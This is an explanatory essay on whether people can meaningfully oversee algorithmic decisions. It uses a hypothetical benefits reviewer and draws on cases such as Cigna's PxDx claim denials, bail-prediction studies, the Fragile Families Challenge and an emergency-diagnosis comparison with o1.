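# The gap in computing ability between people and AI systems, and human oversight of algorithmic decisions

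## What human oversight asks of a person

Human oversight of algorithmic decisions means that a person monitors an automated system and can understand, correct, override or stop it. An algorithmic decision is one about a person or case that a computer system makes or materially shapes, such as a loan refusal, a risk score or a fraud charge. Public agencies, hospitals, banks and employers now make large numbers of these decisions, and laws in many places require them to keep a person somewhere in the process.

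A benefits agency might use a scoring system to assess applications for income support. The system combines each application form with tax, payroll and housing records, several hundred variables in all, to estimate how likely it is that the applicant does not qualify. If the score is above a threshold the agency has chosen, the system proposes a refusal, which an official, the reviewer, must check. She sees the score and the file, and has a few minutes to either approve the refusal or override it with a different decision.

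The official is imaginary, but the setting is realistic. South Africa's social security agency launched a relief grant in May 2020 and relied on an automated system to vet applicants. The High Court later found that system unconstitutional and invalid. The government's appeal was still waiting for a hearing in August 2026, according to the legal scholar Mark Gaffley in Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026).

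### In, on and over the loop

If the agency let the system send refusal letters without an official's involvement, the process would be fully automated. If the system makes a recommendation and the official decides, it is decision support. The distinction is less clear than these labels suggest, because by the time the official opens a file, the system has already selected the data that count and drawn inferences from them. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), makes this point against organisations that think a human signature is enough. A reviewer who accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it shows automation bias, and the process is then effectively automated. The paper's example is Durham Constabulary, an English police force that in 2017 deployed a tool sorting suspects into low, moderate and high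 risk of reoffending. Officers made the final custody decisions but often went along with the tool. The EDPS advises that where reviewers rely this heavily on recommendations, the organisation should presume the process is automated and design its oversight as if the system ran alone.

Writers on the subject usually describe the person's position relative to a loop, the cycle in which a system takes in a case and puts out a decision. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) defines a human in the loop as an individual who takes part in one particular decision made together with an algorithm. The benefits official is in the loop, because no refusal goes out until she acts. She would be on the loop if refusals went out automatically while she watched and could stop one. Her superiors are over the loop. They don't handle individual cases, but they can look at refusal rates across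 months, move the threshold, order the developers to retrain the model, or shut it down.

Three law professors define a human "in the loop" to include people "on the loop," and they don't require the person to be effective. Their definition therefore covers a reviewer who rubber-stamps outputs without really assessing them. They chose this definition because lawmakers so often install such reviewers.

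*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of oversight. Real-time oversight halts or corrects single outputs. Systemic oversight uses aggregate data and leads to redesign or retraining. Compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts. EU legislators use "oversight" in one act, "intervention" in another and "review" in a third. Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto compare these provisions in *A Warm Body in the Loop* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) and want a shared vocabulary. Their more basic point is that it remains unclear what human involvement is meant to achieve and under what conditions it works.

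### What the reviewer is supposed to add

One framework for human oversight, by Gaube and colleagues, grew out of a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany. It defines oversight as deliberate human activity to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a given task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or legal provisions call for it. "Deliberate" means that somebody has to assign the role and train the person for it. Oversight is effective to the extent that it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm. An official who carefully reads every file but prevents none of the wrong refusals is therefore ineffective.

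Crootof and colleagues list nine reasons why a lawmaker might want a person in the loop, and several have little to do with better outcomes. The person may be there to correct the system, take over when it breaks down, give reasons for decisions, protect the dignity of the people affected, or bear responsibility. Other reasons are to slow the process down, link the system to its users, preserve a job, or show that someone has responded to automation. One reviewer often fills several of these roles, and the roles can conflict. An official who is there to slow an agency down will seem to be failing if judged by cases handled per hour.

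For the benefits official four tasks matter most, and they draw on different abilities.

A human reviewer is supposed to catch errors. Some are visible in the file, such as a payroll record that belongs to someone with the same name or a month of income that appears twice. She can find these by reading and comparing, even if she reads slowly. Other errors come from how the model weighs its inputs. Every input is right, but the score is wrong because the model gives too much weight to, say, a recent change of address. To notice that, she needs some independent idea of what the score should have been, which she cannot work out from several hundred variables in a few minutes. Michigan's unemployment insurance agency shows the harm that uncaught errors can do. Without human involvement, its MiDAS system flagged people for fraud, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them did not check,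 and began to take money from their tax refunds and wages. Crootof and colleagues report that a later audit found 93 percent of these determinations to be wrong, compared with 44 percent of those in which a human reviewer took part. The error rate was lower with reviewers, though the cases that reached them may have differed from the rest, and 44 percent is still too high for a working safeguard.

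She is also supposed to bring in facts that the system lacks. A medical risk calculator may assume that blood transfusions are available, which is reasonable for most patients but wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses them. In the benefits case, the missing fact might be a job that ended last week or a hardship that left no documents. The system's ability to weigh hundreds of variables doesn't help if the relevant fact is not among them. To find such facts, the official needs contact with the applicant, knowledge of local circumstances and time to ask. Child welfare caseworkers appear to see their own contribution this way. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) draws on verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers disregarded scores in the middle of the range and attended to very high or very low ones. When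 they departed from a score, they explained that the algorithm put too much emphasis on historical data and lacked context. Their explanations do not establish that the departures were correct. To know how far a new fact should change the outcome, a reviewer also has to know whether the score already reflects it indirectly, so she must again consider how the variables are weighed.

Oversight also requires judgment about values. The system's prediction that applicants with a certain housing history are often ineligible may be correct, but refusing a particular applicant on that ground may still be unfair. Someone must also decide how many eligible people the agency is willing to turn away to stop one ineligible payment. Faster computing cannot settle these questions. However, the official in the loop sees one case at a time, and an unfair pattern may become visible only across thousands of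 cases. The people over the loop are better placed to find it statistically, because they have the aggregate data, and they can change the threshold.

Finally, the official answers for the result. She signs the refusal, gives the applicant reasons and takes the complaint. Crootof and colleagues think it may be legitimate to hold such a person responsible if she had the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. A computational gap does not stop her from signing, but it can make it hard for her to give the real reasons. If she cannot follow how the system produced the score, she can offer the applicant little more than an explanation made up afterwards.

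### Computing ability, judgment and authority

Computational capability here has four parts. Speed is how long a person or machine takes to reach an answer in one case. Volume is how many cases it can handle in a given period. Memory is how much information it can store and retrieve exactly. The fourth is how many variables it can weigh at once. The computational gap is the difference between what a person and a machine can compute with the same time and information. The information must be the same because a machine with better records than the official has an advantage that comes from access rather than computing.

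Human oversight also requires judgment, authority and legal standing, which are different from computing ability. Psychologists writing in 1951 described good judgment as using experiences that are similar, but not identical, to the present situation. An official who has seen forty families lose their flats may recognise another family at risk from a detail that no form records. Authority is the power to make sure an override takes effect. In 2020 the exams regulator Ofqual standardised British school grades with an algorithm, and about 40 percent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS notes that Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. More computing ability would not have helped the group. Legal standing is the recognition that makes an official's act count as the agency's decision. It comes from appointment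 to an office, not from computing speed.

In the framework by Gaube and colleagues, monitoring can succeed only if the relevant information is available to the overseer, who must notice it and interpret it correctly. Intervention can succeed only if a workable intervention exists and the overseer is able to act, which includes having the authority, skill and willingness to do so. The gap in computing ability most affects noticing and interpreting. An agency can grant an official missing authority by memorandum, but it cannot supply the capacity to weigh three hundred variables that way. The gap can also make intervention unworkable when cases move too fast for anyone to stop them.

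### From Fitts's list to the trap

The idea of dividing work by comparing people with machines goes back to air traffic control. In March 1951, ten psychologists led by Paul Fitts of Ohio State University delivered *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman et al., 1951) to the US Air Navigation Development Board. The report set out what people and machines each did better at the time.

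| People did better at | Machines did better at |
|---|---|
| detecting very faint light or sound | reacting fast to control signals and applying force smoothly |
| perceiving patterns of light or sound | repetitive, routine tasks |
| improvising and adapting procedures | holding information briefly, then erasing it |
| keeping large stores of information for years and recalling what is relevant | deductive reasoning, including computation |
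| inductive reasoning | doing many different things at once |
| exercising judgment | |

Computational capability, as used here, covers much of the right-hand column. The left-hand column is out of date. Computers now store large amounts of information for years, and machine learning is a form of inductive reasoning that also perceives patterns in images and sound. The psychologists had warned that nobody could foresee what machines might one day do, and in 1962 Fitts described the list as a trap he had fallen into. *Intuitive interaction flow* (2024) describes how machines took over some human advantages and how designers moved from fixed lists to allocation that changes with the task. It still credits people with an irreplaceable intuitive ability in complex, unstructured work. That may be true, but people were once similarly confident about human inductive reasoning.

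The 1951 report also dealt with monitoring, and that part has held up better. Fitts and colleagues judged that having a person watch machines work, ready to take over, was one of the worst arrangements for keeping that person alert. People left inactive for long periods grow bored and sometimes fall asleep. A controller also can't take over sensibly in an emergency without understanding both the current traffic and what it was shortly before. The psychologists concluded that, as a rule, machines should monitor people. The foreword acknowledged that readers might dispute this, and the report called for tests. Oversight rules for algorithmic decisions still mostly have people monitor machines. *De-skilling, Cognitive Offloading, and Misplaced Responsibilities* (2025) calls the result the monitoring paradox, in which organisations install automated systems because they outperform people, then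 assign people to check whether the systems perform well.

Crootof and colleagues used this history to criticize lawmakers for falling into what they call the "MABA-MABA trap", after "men are better at, machines are better at". A lawmaker sees, correctly, that algorithms handle unusual cases badly and that people are good with context. The lawmaker then adds a person and expects to get the strengths of both, without asking whether a person in that position can fix the problem. The combination also creates new failures. Their clearest example is self-driving cars. The reasoning is that people cope better with strange debris on the road, so the car should hand over control when it meets some. But US safety regulators found sixteen crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot had switched off less than one second before impact, too late for the driver to improvise. The benefits official is in a similar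 position if the agency relies on her ability to recognize hardship but gives her only three minutes and a number whose basis she cannot examine.

People may still be useful in the loop despite this objection. Those who raise it disagree among themselves about the merits of human and machine decisions, and they take no side on which should prevail. They advise stating what the person is there to do, then designing the whole system, including training, interface and time, so that the person can do it. Evidence is needed to establish how often reviewers succeed.

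Better design would solve a good part of the official's problem, but even with a clear role, full authority, a decent interface and an hour for each file, she could not have produced the score herself. She may still be able to oversee it. *The generative paradox* (2026), which is about human capability and AI, observes that a person may understand a result reached with AI yet be unable to reconstruct it. Understanding might be enough for some of her four tasks but not for others. This leaves open what a person can oversee when they could not have computed the result.

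## How large the gap is: speed, volume and number of variables

An official who could not have produced a score may still be able to check it, but she must first read the file, and people take in information slowly. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate a rate of about 10 bits per second for almost every kind of human behaviour they found measurements for. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The senses gather about a billion bits per second, so on this estimate a person acts on roughly one part in a hundred million of that information.

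### Ten bits per second

The two Caltech neuroscientists ran no new experiments. They collected a century of laboratory studies, sports records and typing data, and asked how many different actions a person could have chosen in the time taken. They ignored differences that don't matter to the task, such as how hard a typist strikes a key. An advanced typist manages 120 words a minute, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit:

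2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

Typists rely on that predictability. When they have to copy random characters, their speed drops sharply.

Finger movement might limit a typist's speed, so Zheng and Meister also looked at tasks that separate perceiving from moving. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it. The cube has about 2^65 arrangements, so identifying one of them takes 65 bits. A record holder identified the arrangement in about 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits per second. Memorising a shuffled deck of cards in 12.74 seconds is a rate of about 18 bits per second, and memorising 1,467 binary digits in five minutes is a rate of about 5. The sensory figure comes from the eye, which has six million cone cells that can each transmit about 270 bits per second.

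The figure of ten bits per second is an order-of-magnitude estimate. The same paper lists 28 to 45 bits per second for reading English and 30 to 50 for recognising objects, so the higher figures are a fairer estimate for an official who reads all day.

Some critics object that the measure counts only what people consciously notice and can report, while the brain may absorb far more without awareness. Meister told Neith, in *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*, that this is possible in principle but that he knows of no demonstrated case. Colin Camerer, a behavioural economist at Caltech, suspects that experiments struggle to show what the brain can do and wants studies of much harder tasks at which experts excel. His doubt matters for oversight because a decision about hardship, unlike typing or card memorising, often has no single right answer. The philosopher Frederick Eberhardt noted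 that AI systems process vastly more than 10 bits per second and yet, in his view, produced only a glimmer of human thought. His low opinion of AI is now out of date, but he was right that bit rate is a poor guide to the quality of a judgment.

The figure also depends on what a person already knows. An official who has handled thousands of similar files can predict much of the next one, so she needs to take in fewer bits than a newcomer does.

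A language model that writes 75 words a second, an ordinary speed for a commercial service, produces about 375 bits per second, calculated the same way as for the typist. That is nearly forty times the typist's rate, and the provider can run many copies at once. The difference in reading is larger. In 2024 Google already offered a model with a context window (the amount of text a model can take into account at once) of a million tokens, or word fragments. That is about 750,000 words, and a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to read them. The model may not use every line of such a long text correctly. The benefits agency's scoring system may be much simpler than a language model. If it computes a weighted sum of 300 variables, it needs about 600 multiplications and additions, which an ordinary processor finishes in about a millionth of a second.

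### Twelve minutes a file

Suppose each benefits file is 3,000 words long. At 250 words a minute, the official needs 12 minutes to read one, so she can read 40 in an eight-hour day. If the system decides 10,000 cases a day, the agency needs 250 people to read all the files. A single reviewer would have 2.88 seconds a case, enough to read 12 words.

| Files to review each day | Reviewers needed for full reading | Time per file if one person reviews them all |
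|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (every case) | 250 | 2.88 seconds |
| 1,000 (refusals only, if one case in ten is a refusal) | 25 | 28.8 seconds |
| 400 (a sample) | 10 | 72 seconds |
| 40 | 1 | 12 minutes |

These numbers understate the agency's work, because they leave no time for thinking, writing reasons or phoning an employer. If deciding takes as long as reading, full review needs 500 people. Reviewing only refusals needs far fewer staff, but reviewers would never find the people whom the system wrongly approved.

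### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Doctors at the American health insurer Cigna denied over 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to internal records reported in ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023). Cigna's system, PxDx (short for procedure-to-diagnosis), checks whether the diagnosis on a claim is one for which the company accepts the test or treatment. If it isn't, the system sends the claim to a company doctor for denial. Former employees said that doctors signed these denials in batches without opening patient files, and one described submitting 50 in ten seconds. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in two months, which would take about 40 hours at 1.2 seconds each.

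A doctor could compare a diagnosis with a list herself, so the gap here is one of volume. The former employees said that no one looked at facts outside the system. Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency, and Cigna refused to pay for it as medically unnecessary. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor reviewed the claim more slowly but upheld the refusal because the records showed no earlier deficiency. An independent doctor then read the medical record and found the test justified, seven months after van Terheyden had taken it.

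Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete." It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings and does not deny anyone care, because the reviews take place after treatment. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing that sets out both sides' positions, the company's lawyers call the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. They say the doctors look at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial, and that the policies already incorporate the medical evidence. A short look may be enough if the policy settles the question, but it would not have been enough for van Terheyden, whose justification was in his medical record.

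Neither account shows how many denials were wrong. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) reported that around 80 percent of the denials customers appealed were overturned. But people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, and Cigna had estimated in an internal document that only 5 percent of people would appeal a denial.

Policyholders sued Cigna in California in 2023. In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd dismissed their claim for the denied benefits, but let claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition go ahead. He did so in view of Cigna's own requirement that a human doctor evaluate the need for care, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). Two named plaintiffs remained in August 2026, when both sides filed a *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) that would give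 them until March 2027 to argue whether the case can proceed as a class action. The court had already set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar suit is under way in Connecticut. No court has yet decided how long the doctors spent on each claim or whether that was long enough.

### Following the calculation

Reading a file tells the official what went into a score. To confirm the score itself by hand, she would have to follow the calculation. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, tested how well people do this. They recruited 1,000 people online and analysed the answers of the 930 who passed an addition check and said they had fully tried. Each participant worked through three small models:

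- a decision tree, which is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions
- a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the sum into a probability
- a neural network with a single hidden layer of three nodes.

The data were artificial, so that nobody could use outside knowledge, and had two to five variables. Participants first calculated the model's yes-or-no answer for one input. They then predicted its answer after a small change to that input, this time without blanks for redoing the calculation.

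| Model | Right on the original input | Right after the change | Right on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Guessing would give 50 percent on either task, so people did no better than chance at predicting how a change would affect the neural network's output. An applicant might ask the benefits official this kind of question, such as whether the system would have refused her if she had not moved house in March.

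Slack and colleagues also counted the operations a computer performs for each input. In one decision tree, one input took 17 operations and another took 32. People took longer when there were more operations, and some spent over half an hour on a neural network. Accuracy fell as operations increased for decision trees, but the other two models showed no clear trend, perhaps because their operation counts varied less or because some participants never understood the task. The researchers suggest that people may struggle above about 100 operations. Only neural networks in the study were that large, so either the type of model or its size could explain the difficulty. The participants were members of the public paid $3.50 for the whole survey, and a trained auditor would presumably do better. Still, the weighted sum of 300 variables takes about six times as many operations as that tentative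 limit.

A patient official with a free day could nevertheless work through 600 sums. The philosopher Paul Humphreys, writing about computer simulation in 2009, was interested in processes that no one could fully understand, however patient. He called a process opaque to a person at a given time if she does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, meaning those that bear on what she can know about the result. It is essentially opaque to her if, given the kind of being she is, she could never know them all. A court order can end a vendor's secrecy, and a course can make up for missing training, but neither helps when checking the calculation would take longer than a human lifetime. A language model with 100 billion parameters that uses each of them in one multiplication and one addition performs 200 billion operations to produce a single token. A person doing one operation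 a second without sleeping would need more than 6,000 years to do the same.

How much this matters for oversight depends on which elements are relevant. An official who only needs to know how often the system is right about applicants like this one can learn that from its past results. If she has to give the applicant the actual reasons for a refusal, she needs to know many more of the steps. Opacity in this sense also depends on who is trying to understand the system. A team of auditors with computers can run tests that one official cannot, and people can sometimes check a result without redoing the work that produced it.

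### When checking costs more than deciding

Organisations also have to decide whether checking is worth paying for. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, built a model in which the cost of automating a task falls faster than the cost of verifying the result. They place all tasks on a line from 0 to 1, from easiest to hardest to automate. In the simpler version of the model, the two costs for task *i* are:

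cost to automate = *i* / *K*

cost to verify = *w* × *t* / *S*

*K* is computing power combined with reusable knowledge, *w* is the wage, and *S* is the checker's stock of experience. *t* is the feedback delay, the time before anyone finds out whether the result of that task was right. A programmer learns of a compiler error in milliseconds, while an investor in a new company may wait years. Catalini and colleagues count the delay as a cost because somebody remains responsible for any undetected error in the meantime.

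Firms automate a task when doing so costs less than the wage, and they can afford to verify it when verification costs less than a budget, *B*. These two conditions divide tasks into four zones.

| | Affordable to verify | Too costly to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| **Costly to automate** | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

The "measurability gap" is the share of tasks that are cheap to automate minus the share that are affordable to verify. This figure can be misleading because it doesn't show how many tasks are both. If 60 percent of tasks are cheap to automate and 60 percent are affordable to verify, the gap is zero. But if only 30 percent are both, another 30 percent are cheap to automate but not affordable to verify, which puts them in the "runaway risk zone". Catalini and colleagues recognise this and say that the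 tasks in that zone drive the risk.

Doubling *K* halves the cost of automating every task. Experience, *S*, grows only through practice, and it fades. In the model, it settles at the share of time people spend practising divided by the rate at which it fades. If it fades at 10 percent a year and officials spend half their time on routine cases, *S* settles at 5. If machines take over most of those cases and officials spend only a fifth of their time on them, *S* falls to 2, and verification costs two and a half times as much at the same wage. Simulated cases could replace some of the lost practice.

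Cigna's older practice fits the model fairly well. Former executives told ProPublica that processing a denial in the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars, so the company found it less expensive to pay cheaper claims. In the model's terms, verification cost more than the budget allowed. PxDx made denials cheap, but according to the former employees, it did so by removing the careful review.

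The prediction that the gap will widen follows largely from the assumptions. Catalini and colleagues assume that computing power keeps growing and that human checking depends on slowly acquired experience, and the simpler version takes wages and budgets as given. They also assume that AI systems checking other AI systems will share blind spots, and they include a penalty for this without measuring it. The formula leaves out reading time, so a 30-word file and a 3,000-word file cost the same to verify if the truth about both emerges equally soon. This describes the benefits office poorly. The formula is more useful for showing what an agency or lawmaker could change. Faster appeals and better records shorten *t*, practice raises *S*, and liability for wrong refusals gives the agency a reason to raise *B*.

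### Sampling and the time that automation saves

Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, doubt that general-purpose AI saves much work once its output is properly reviewed. They write about British police forces, which face pressure to use it to summarise evidence and triage reports. They consider oversight workable for a narrow tool that produces a risk score, because the officer adds context and doesn't have to repeat the tool's calculation. But a written analysis replaces what the officer would have produced herself, so to find an error she must already know the right analysis or work it out. Proper review therefore takes the same time, attention and expertise that the force adopted the software to free.

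Suppose an analyst needs an hour to read and summarise a set of witness statements, and software writes the summary in seconds. If she spends 45 minutes reading the statements to check it, the force saves 15 minutes. If she only skims the summary for five minutes, the force saves 55, but she learns little more than whether the summary sounds plausible. Relins and Birks put the point too strongly for some errors, because she can check a quotation by searching for it in the original statement, without redoing the analysis. Omissions are harder to catch because nothing in the summary shows what is missing.

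An agency could try to keep most of the saving by checking only a sample of decisions. If the benefits agency picks 400 of its 10,000 daily cases at random, ten reviewers can read them in full. If 5 percent of all decisions are wrong and the reviewers recognise every mistake, their estimate of the error rate will usually be within about two percentage points of the true rate. Sampling therefore largely avoids the trade-off when the aim is to measure the system's overall performance, because ten reviewers can do what would otherwise take 250.

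The sample helps the applicants much less. It will contain about 20 of the 500 wrong decisions made that day, and the other 480 take effect. Rare faults are also easy to miss. If a fault affects ten cases a day, a daily sample of 400 will miss it on about two days in three, although the chance of missing it on all five days of a working week is only about 13 percent. The agency could add cases close to the refusal threshold, where mistakes are probably more common, but it would still need random cases to find errors the system makes with high confidence.

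Sampling also requires reviewers to be able to recognize mistakes. For predictions about eligibility, the agency can later compare the sampled decisions with payroll records or the results of appeals. Relins and Birks point out that open-ended prose often has no agreed standard of correctness, so two careful reviewers could read the same sample of police summaries and report different error rates. Where there is a standard, sampling gives the managers who oversee the system good grounds for changing the threshold or switching the system off, but applicants whose files weren't sampled still get no review.

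## What AI does that people cannot, and how strong the evidence is

Whether reviewers can recognise a wrong decision, given time to look at it, depends on what the machine does better than they do. Writers often mean different things when they say that AI does what people cannot. The machine may do a person's task faster, do it with fewer errors, or detect something in the data that a person cannot, however long she looks.

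How well the benefits official can check the system's decisions depends on which advantage it has. If it is only faster, she can check any refusal by doing the work herself. If it is more accurate, she can still do the work, but when her answer differs from the system's, hers is more often the wrong one. If it relies on something she cannot detect, she has no answer of her own to compare with it. People who want the system to decide usually argue that it is more accurate, and evidence that it is faster doesn't support that argument.

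### Speed: tracing hearts

To measure how well a heart pumps, someone first has to trace the edges of its chambers on a scan. Ten experts did this by hand for UK Biobank, a British health research project. Only 4,928 of its 78,166 participants with heart scans have such outlines, according to Lee, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2025), in *An investigation into the causes of race bias*. Software can trace the rest, but it detects nothing that the experts can't, since developers train it on the experts' outlines and judge it by how closely it matches them.

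*Fairness in Cardiac Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, a study of 5,903 UK Biobank participants, reports that the AI's outlines overlapped with hand-drawn ones by about 94 percent for white participants and 86 to 89 percent for those from minority ethnic groups. An expert who retraced a badly outlined scan would see the fault, so ordinary review can find it if somebody pays for the expert's time. Cigna's check of diagnoses against a list is another case in which the system's advantage is speed.

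### Accuracy: bail and the people nobody released

Much of the case for machine accuracy in public decisions goes back to *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), a study of New York City bail hearings by Jon Kleinberg and four colleagues. At these hearings a judge decides whether to release a defendant until trial, and New York law required judges to consider only the risk that the defendant would not return to court. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model to estimate that risk from the current charge, the criminal record and the defendant's age. Judges had released almost half of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1 percent, and 56 percent of those released failed to appear.

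This result may make the judges look worse than they were, because nobody knows whether the jailed defendants would have missed their court dates if released. Suppose a judge jails a man with a short record because the man says in court that he is leaving the state. The model has only the short record, so it would recommend releasing him. If researchers assume that he would have behaved like other men with short records, they count the judge's good decision as a mistake.

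Kleinberg and colleagues got around part of this problem by using the fact that some judges are more lenient than others. For example, a court might assign 100 cases to each of two judges more or less at random, so that the two groups of defendants are alike. One judge releases 90 people and the other releases 80. The researchers let the model choose ten of the lenient judge's 90 to jail, then compare the remaining 80 with the 80 whom the stricter judge released. Everyone in both groups was released, so their outcomes are on record and nobody has to guess what a jailed person would have done. In such comparisons, the model's choices led to fewer missed court dates than the stricter judges' choices.

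The method tests only the model's choices of whom to jail in addition to those the lenient judges jailed, so it cannot show that the model would be right to release anyone those judges jailed. The study's best-known figures depend on such releases. A simulated policy cut missed court dates by up to 24.7 percent with the same number of people in jail, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9 percent with no more missed dates. To get these figures, the researchers had to estimate outcomes for jailed defendants from those of similar people who were released. The gain shrank but did not disappear when they assumed that jailed defendants were riskier than their records suggested.

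There is good evidence that the model ranked defendants better than the judges did, but weaker evidence on the size of the benefit. *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* describes the welfare gains in bail decisions as predicted, and adds that algorithms don't necessarily beat people in deeply uncertain settings. A simulation also leaves out how judges would respond to the model's advice. The gap in the records exists wherever a refusal prevents the outcome from happening. A bank never finds out whether the people it turned away would have repaid, but the benefits agency can check its refusals against payroll records.

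### Two inputs against 137

In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018), Julia Dressel and Hany Farid compared people's guesses with the predictions of COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will commit another crime. They paid people on the internet to read short descriptions of 1,000 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and guess who would reoffend within two years. Each description gave seven facts, while COMPAS can draw on 137 items of information about each person. The majority guess was right for 67 percent of the defendants and COMPAS for 65 percent. A formula that used only age and number of previous convictions did about as well.

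Zhiyuan Lin and three colleagues replied in *The Limits of Human Predictions of Recidivism* (2020) that the experiment had made the task unusually easy for people. Participants learned after every guess whether they had been right, which judges rarely do, and nearly half the defendants had reoffended, so a rough sense of the odds was enough. Lin and colleagues first reproduced the original result. They then withheld the feedback, asked about crimes that few defendants went on to commit, and supplied more information about each defendant. The algorithms then generally did better than the participants, and in some tests were right almost 90 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for people.

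The 90 percent accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because if one defendant in ten reoffends, a rule that predicts nobody will is right 90 percent of the time and identifies no one. The participants' mistakes were largely about the overall rate, since without feedback they expected far too many people to commit rare crimes. The benefits official may share this weakness if she sees mostly suspicious files. It also means that *Psychological AI* overgeneralizes when it states that COMPAS predicts no better than poorly paid online workers. But the reply did not refute the finding about the two-input formula. The machine's advantage in this setting seems to come from applying the same weights every time and keeping to the base rate, and very little from weighing more variables than a person can hold in mind.

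A much larger test, the Fragile Families Challenge, supports the same conclusion. Matthew Salganik and more than a hundred colleagues reported it in *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration* (2020). The organisers took data from a study that had followed 4,242 American families since the birth of a child, and gave 160 research teams nearly 13,000 variables from the child's first nine years. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including eviction, material hardship and school grades.

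The organisers scored the predictions on a scale where 0 is no better than always guessing the average and 1 is a perfect forecast. The best entries scored about 0.2 for hardship and grades and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A regression with four variables, three about the mother at the time of the birth and one about the family's situation when the child was nine, predicted almost as well as the winning entries. Thousands of extra variables barely improved the predictions, even though these outcomes are similar to those a benefits agency cares about.

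The teams built their models in 2017, and current models are far stronger, but a stronger model would still have to work from the same records. A survey of nine-year-olds cannot include later events, such as a factory closure five years afterwards. More data may help more than better methods. In 2023 a team led by Germans Savcisens trained a language-model architecture on Danish registers, which record jobs, income and medical contacts for millions of residents. Their model predicted death within four years more accurately than the simpler methods they compared it with. Death is a different outcome from eviction, and few agencies have records like Denmark's, but the result is a reason not to assume that scores will always be as low as they were in the Challenge.

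### Accuracy: diagnosis in an emergency department

Medicine now has the stronger evidence that a machine can be more accurate than trained professionals. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's o1, a model that works through a problem in steps before answering, with two experienced doctors on 76 randomly selected patients from a Boston emergency department. The model and the doctors received the same text from each patient's record at three points: when a nurse first assessed the patient, after an emergency doctor had examined them, and on admission to a ward or intensive care. Each listed up to five possible diagnoses. Two other doctors graded the lists without being told which were the model's, and mostly said they couldn't tell.

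| Exact or very close diagnosis on the list | o1 | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First assessment | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency doctor's examination | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| On admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

Among the 76 patients, the model led the better doctor by nine patients at first assessment and by two on admission. The differences were statistically significant only at the first two stages. The model's advantage was greatest when the least information was available, whereas one would expect the opposite if the advantage came from processing long records.

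*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) is an earlier version of the paper, and the journal version dropped "superhuman" from the title. The earlier version describes the method in more detail. The comparison doctors were specialists in internal medicine, not emergency medicine, and they saw only the text. From the second stage on, that text included the treating doctor's account of the examination and her reasoning, so the model was interpreting what a person at the bedside had already noticed and chosen to record.

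The two doctors in the emergency test had no AI to help them, but some doctors in another part of the study did. On five written cases about how to treat a patient, o1-preview, an early release of o1, had a median score of 89 percent. Doctors with AI scored 41 percent, and doctors with ordinary reference works scored 34. But the doctors' scores came from an earlier study, in which the AI was GPT-4, an older model that scored 42 percent on its own. So o1-preview beat doctors who had a much weaker assistant, and we don't know how doctors would have done with o1-preview. In a letter about the study, *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, allenlimd argues that the 55-point gap between the model and doctors without AI is not clear evidence that the model is better. A scoring sheet that gives points for each sensible step may also favour long answers, which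 are easy for a model to write.

Naming a disease is a small part of emergency care. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey objected that the press release referred to emergency room decisions, when the model had given second opinions and managed no patients. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield noted that the paper does not analyse where the model fails or for whom. Peter Brodeur himself told Fortune (2026) that AI tends to suggest unnecessary tests, which can do more harm than good.

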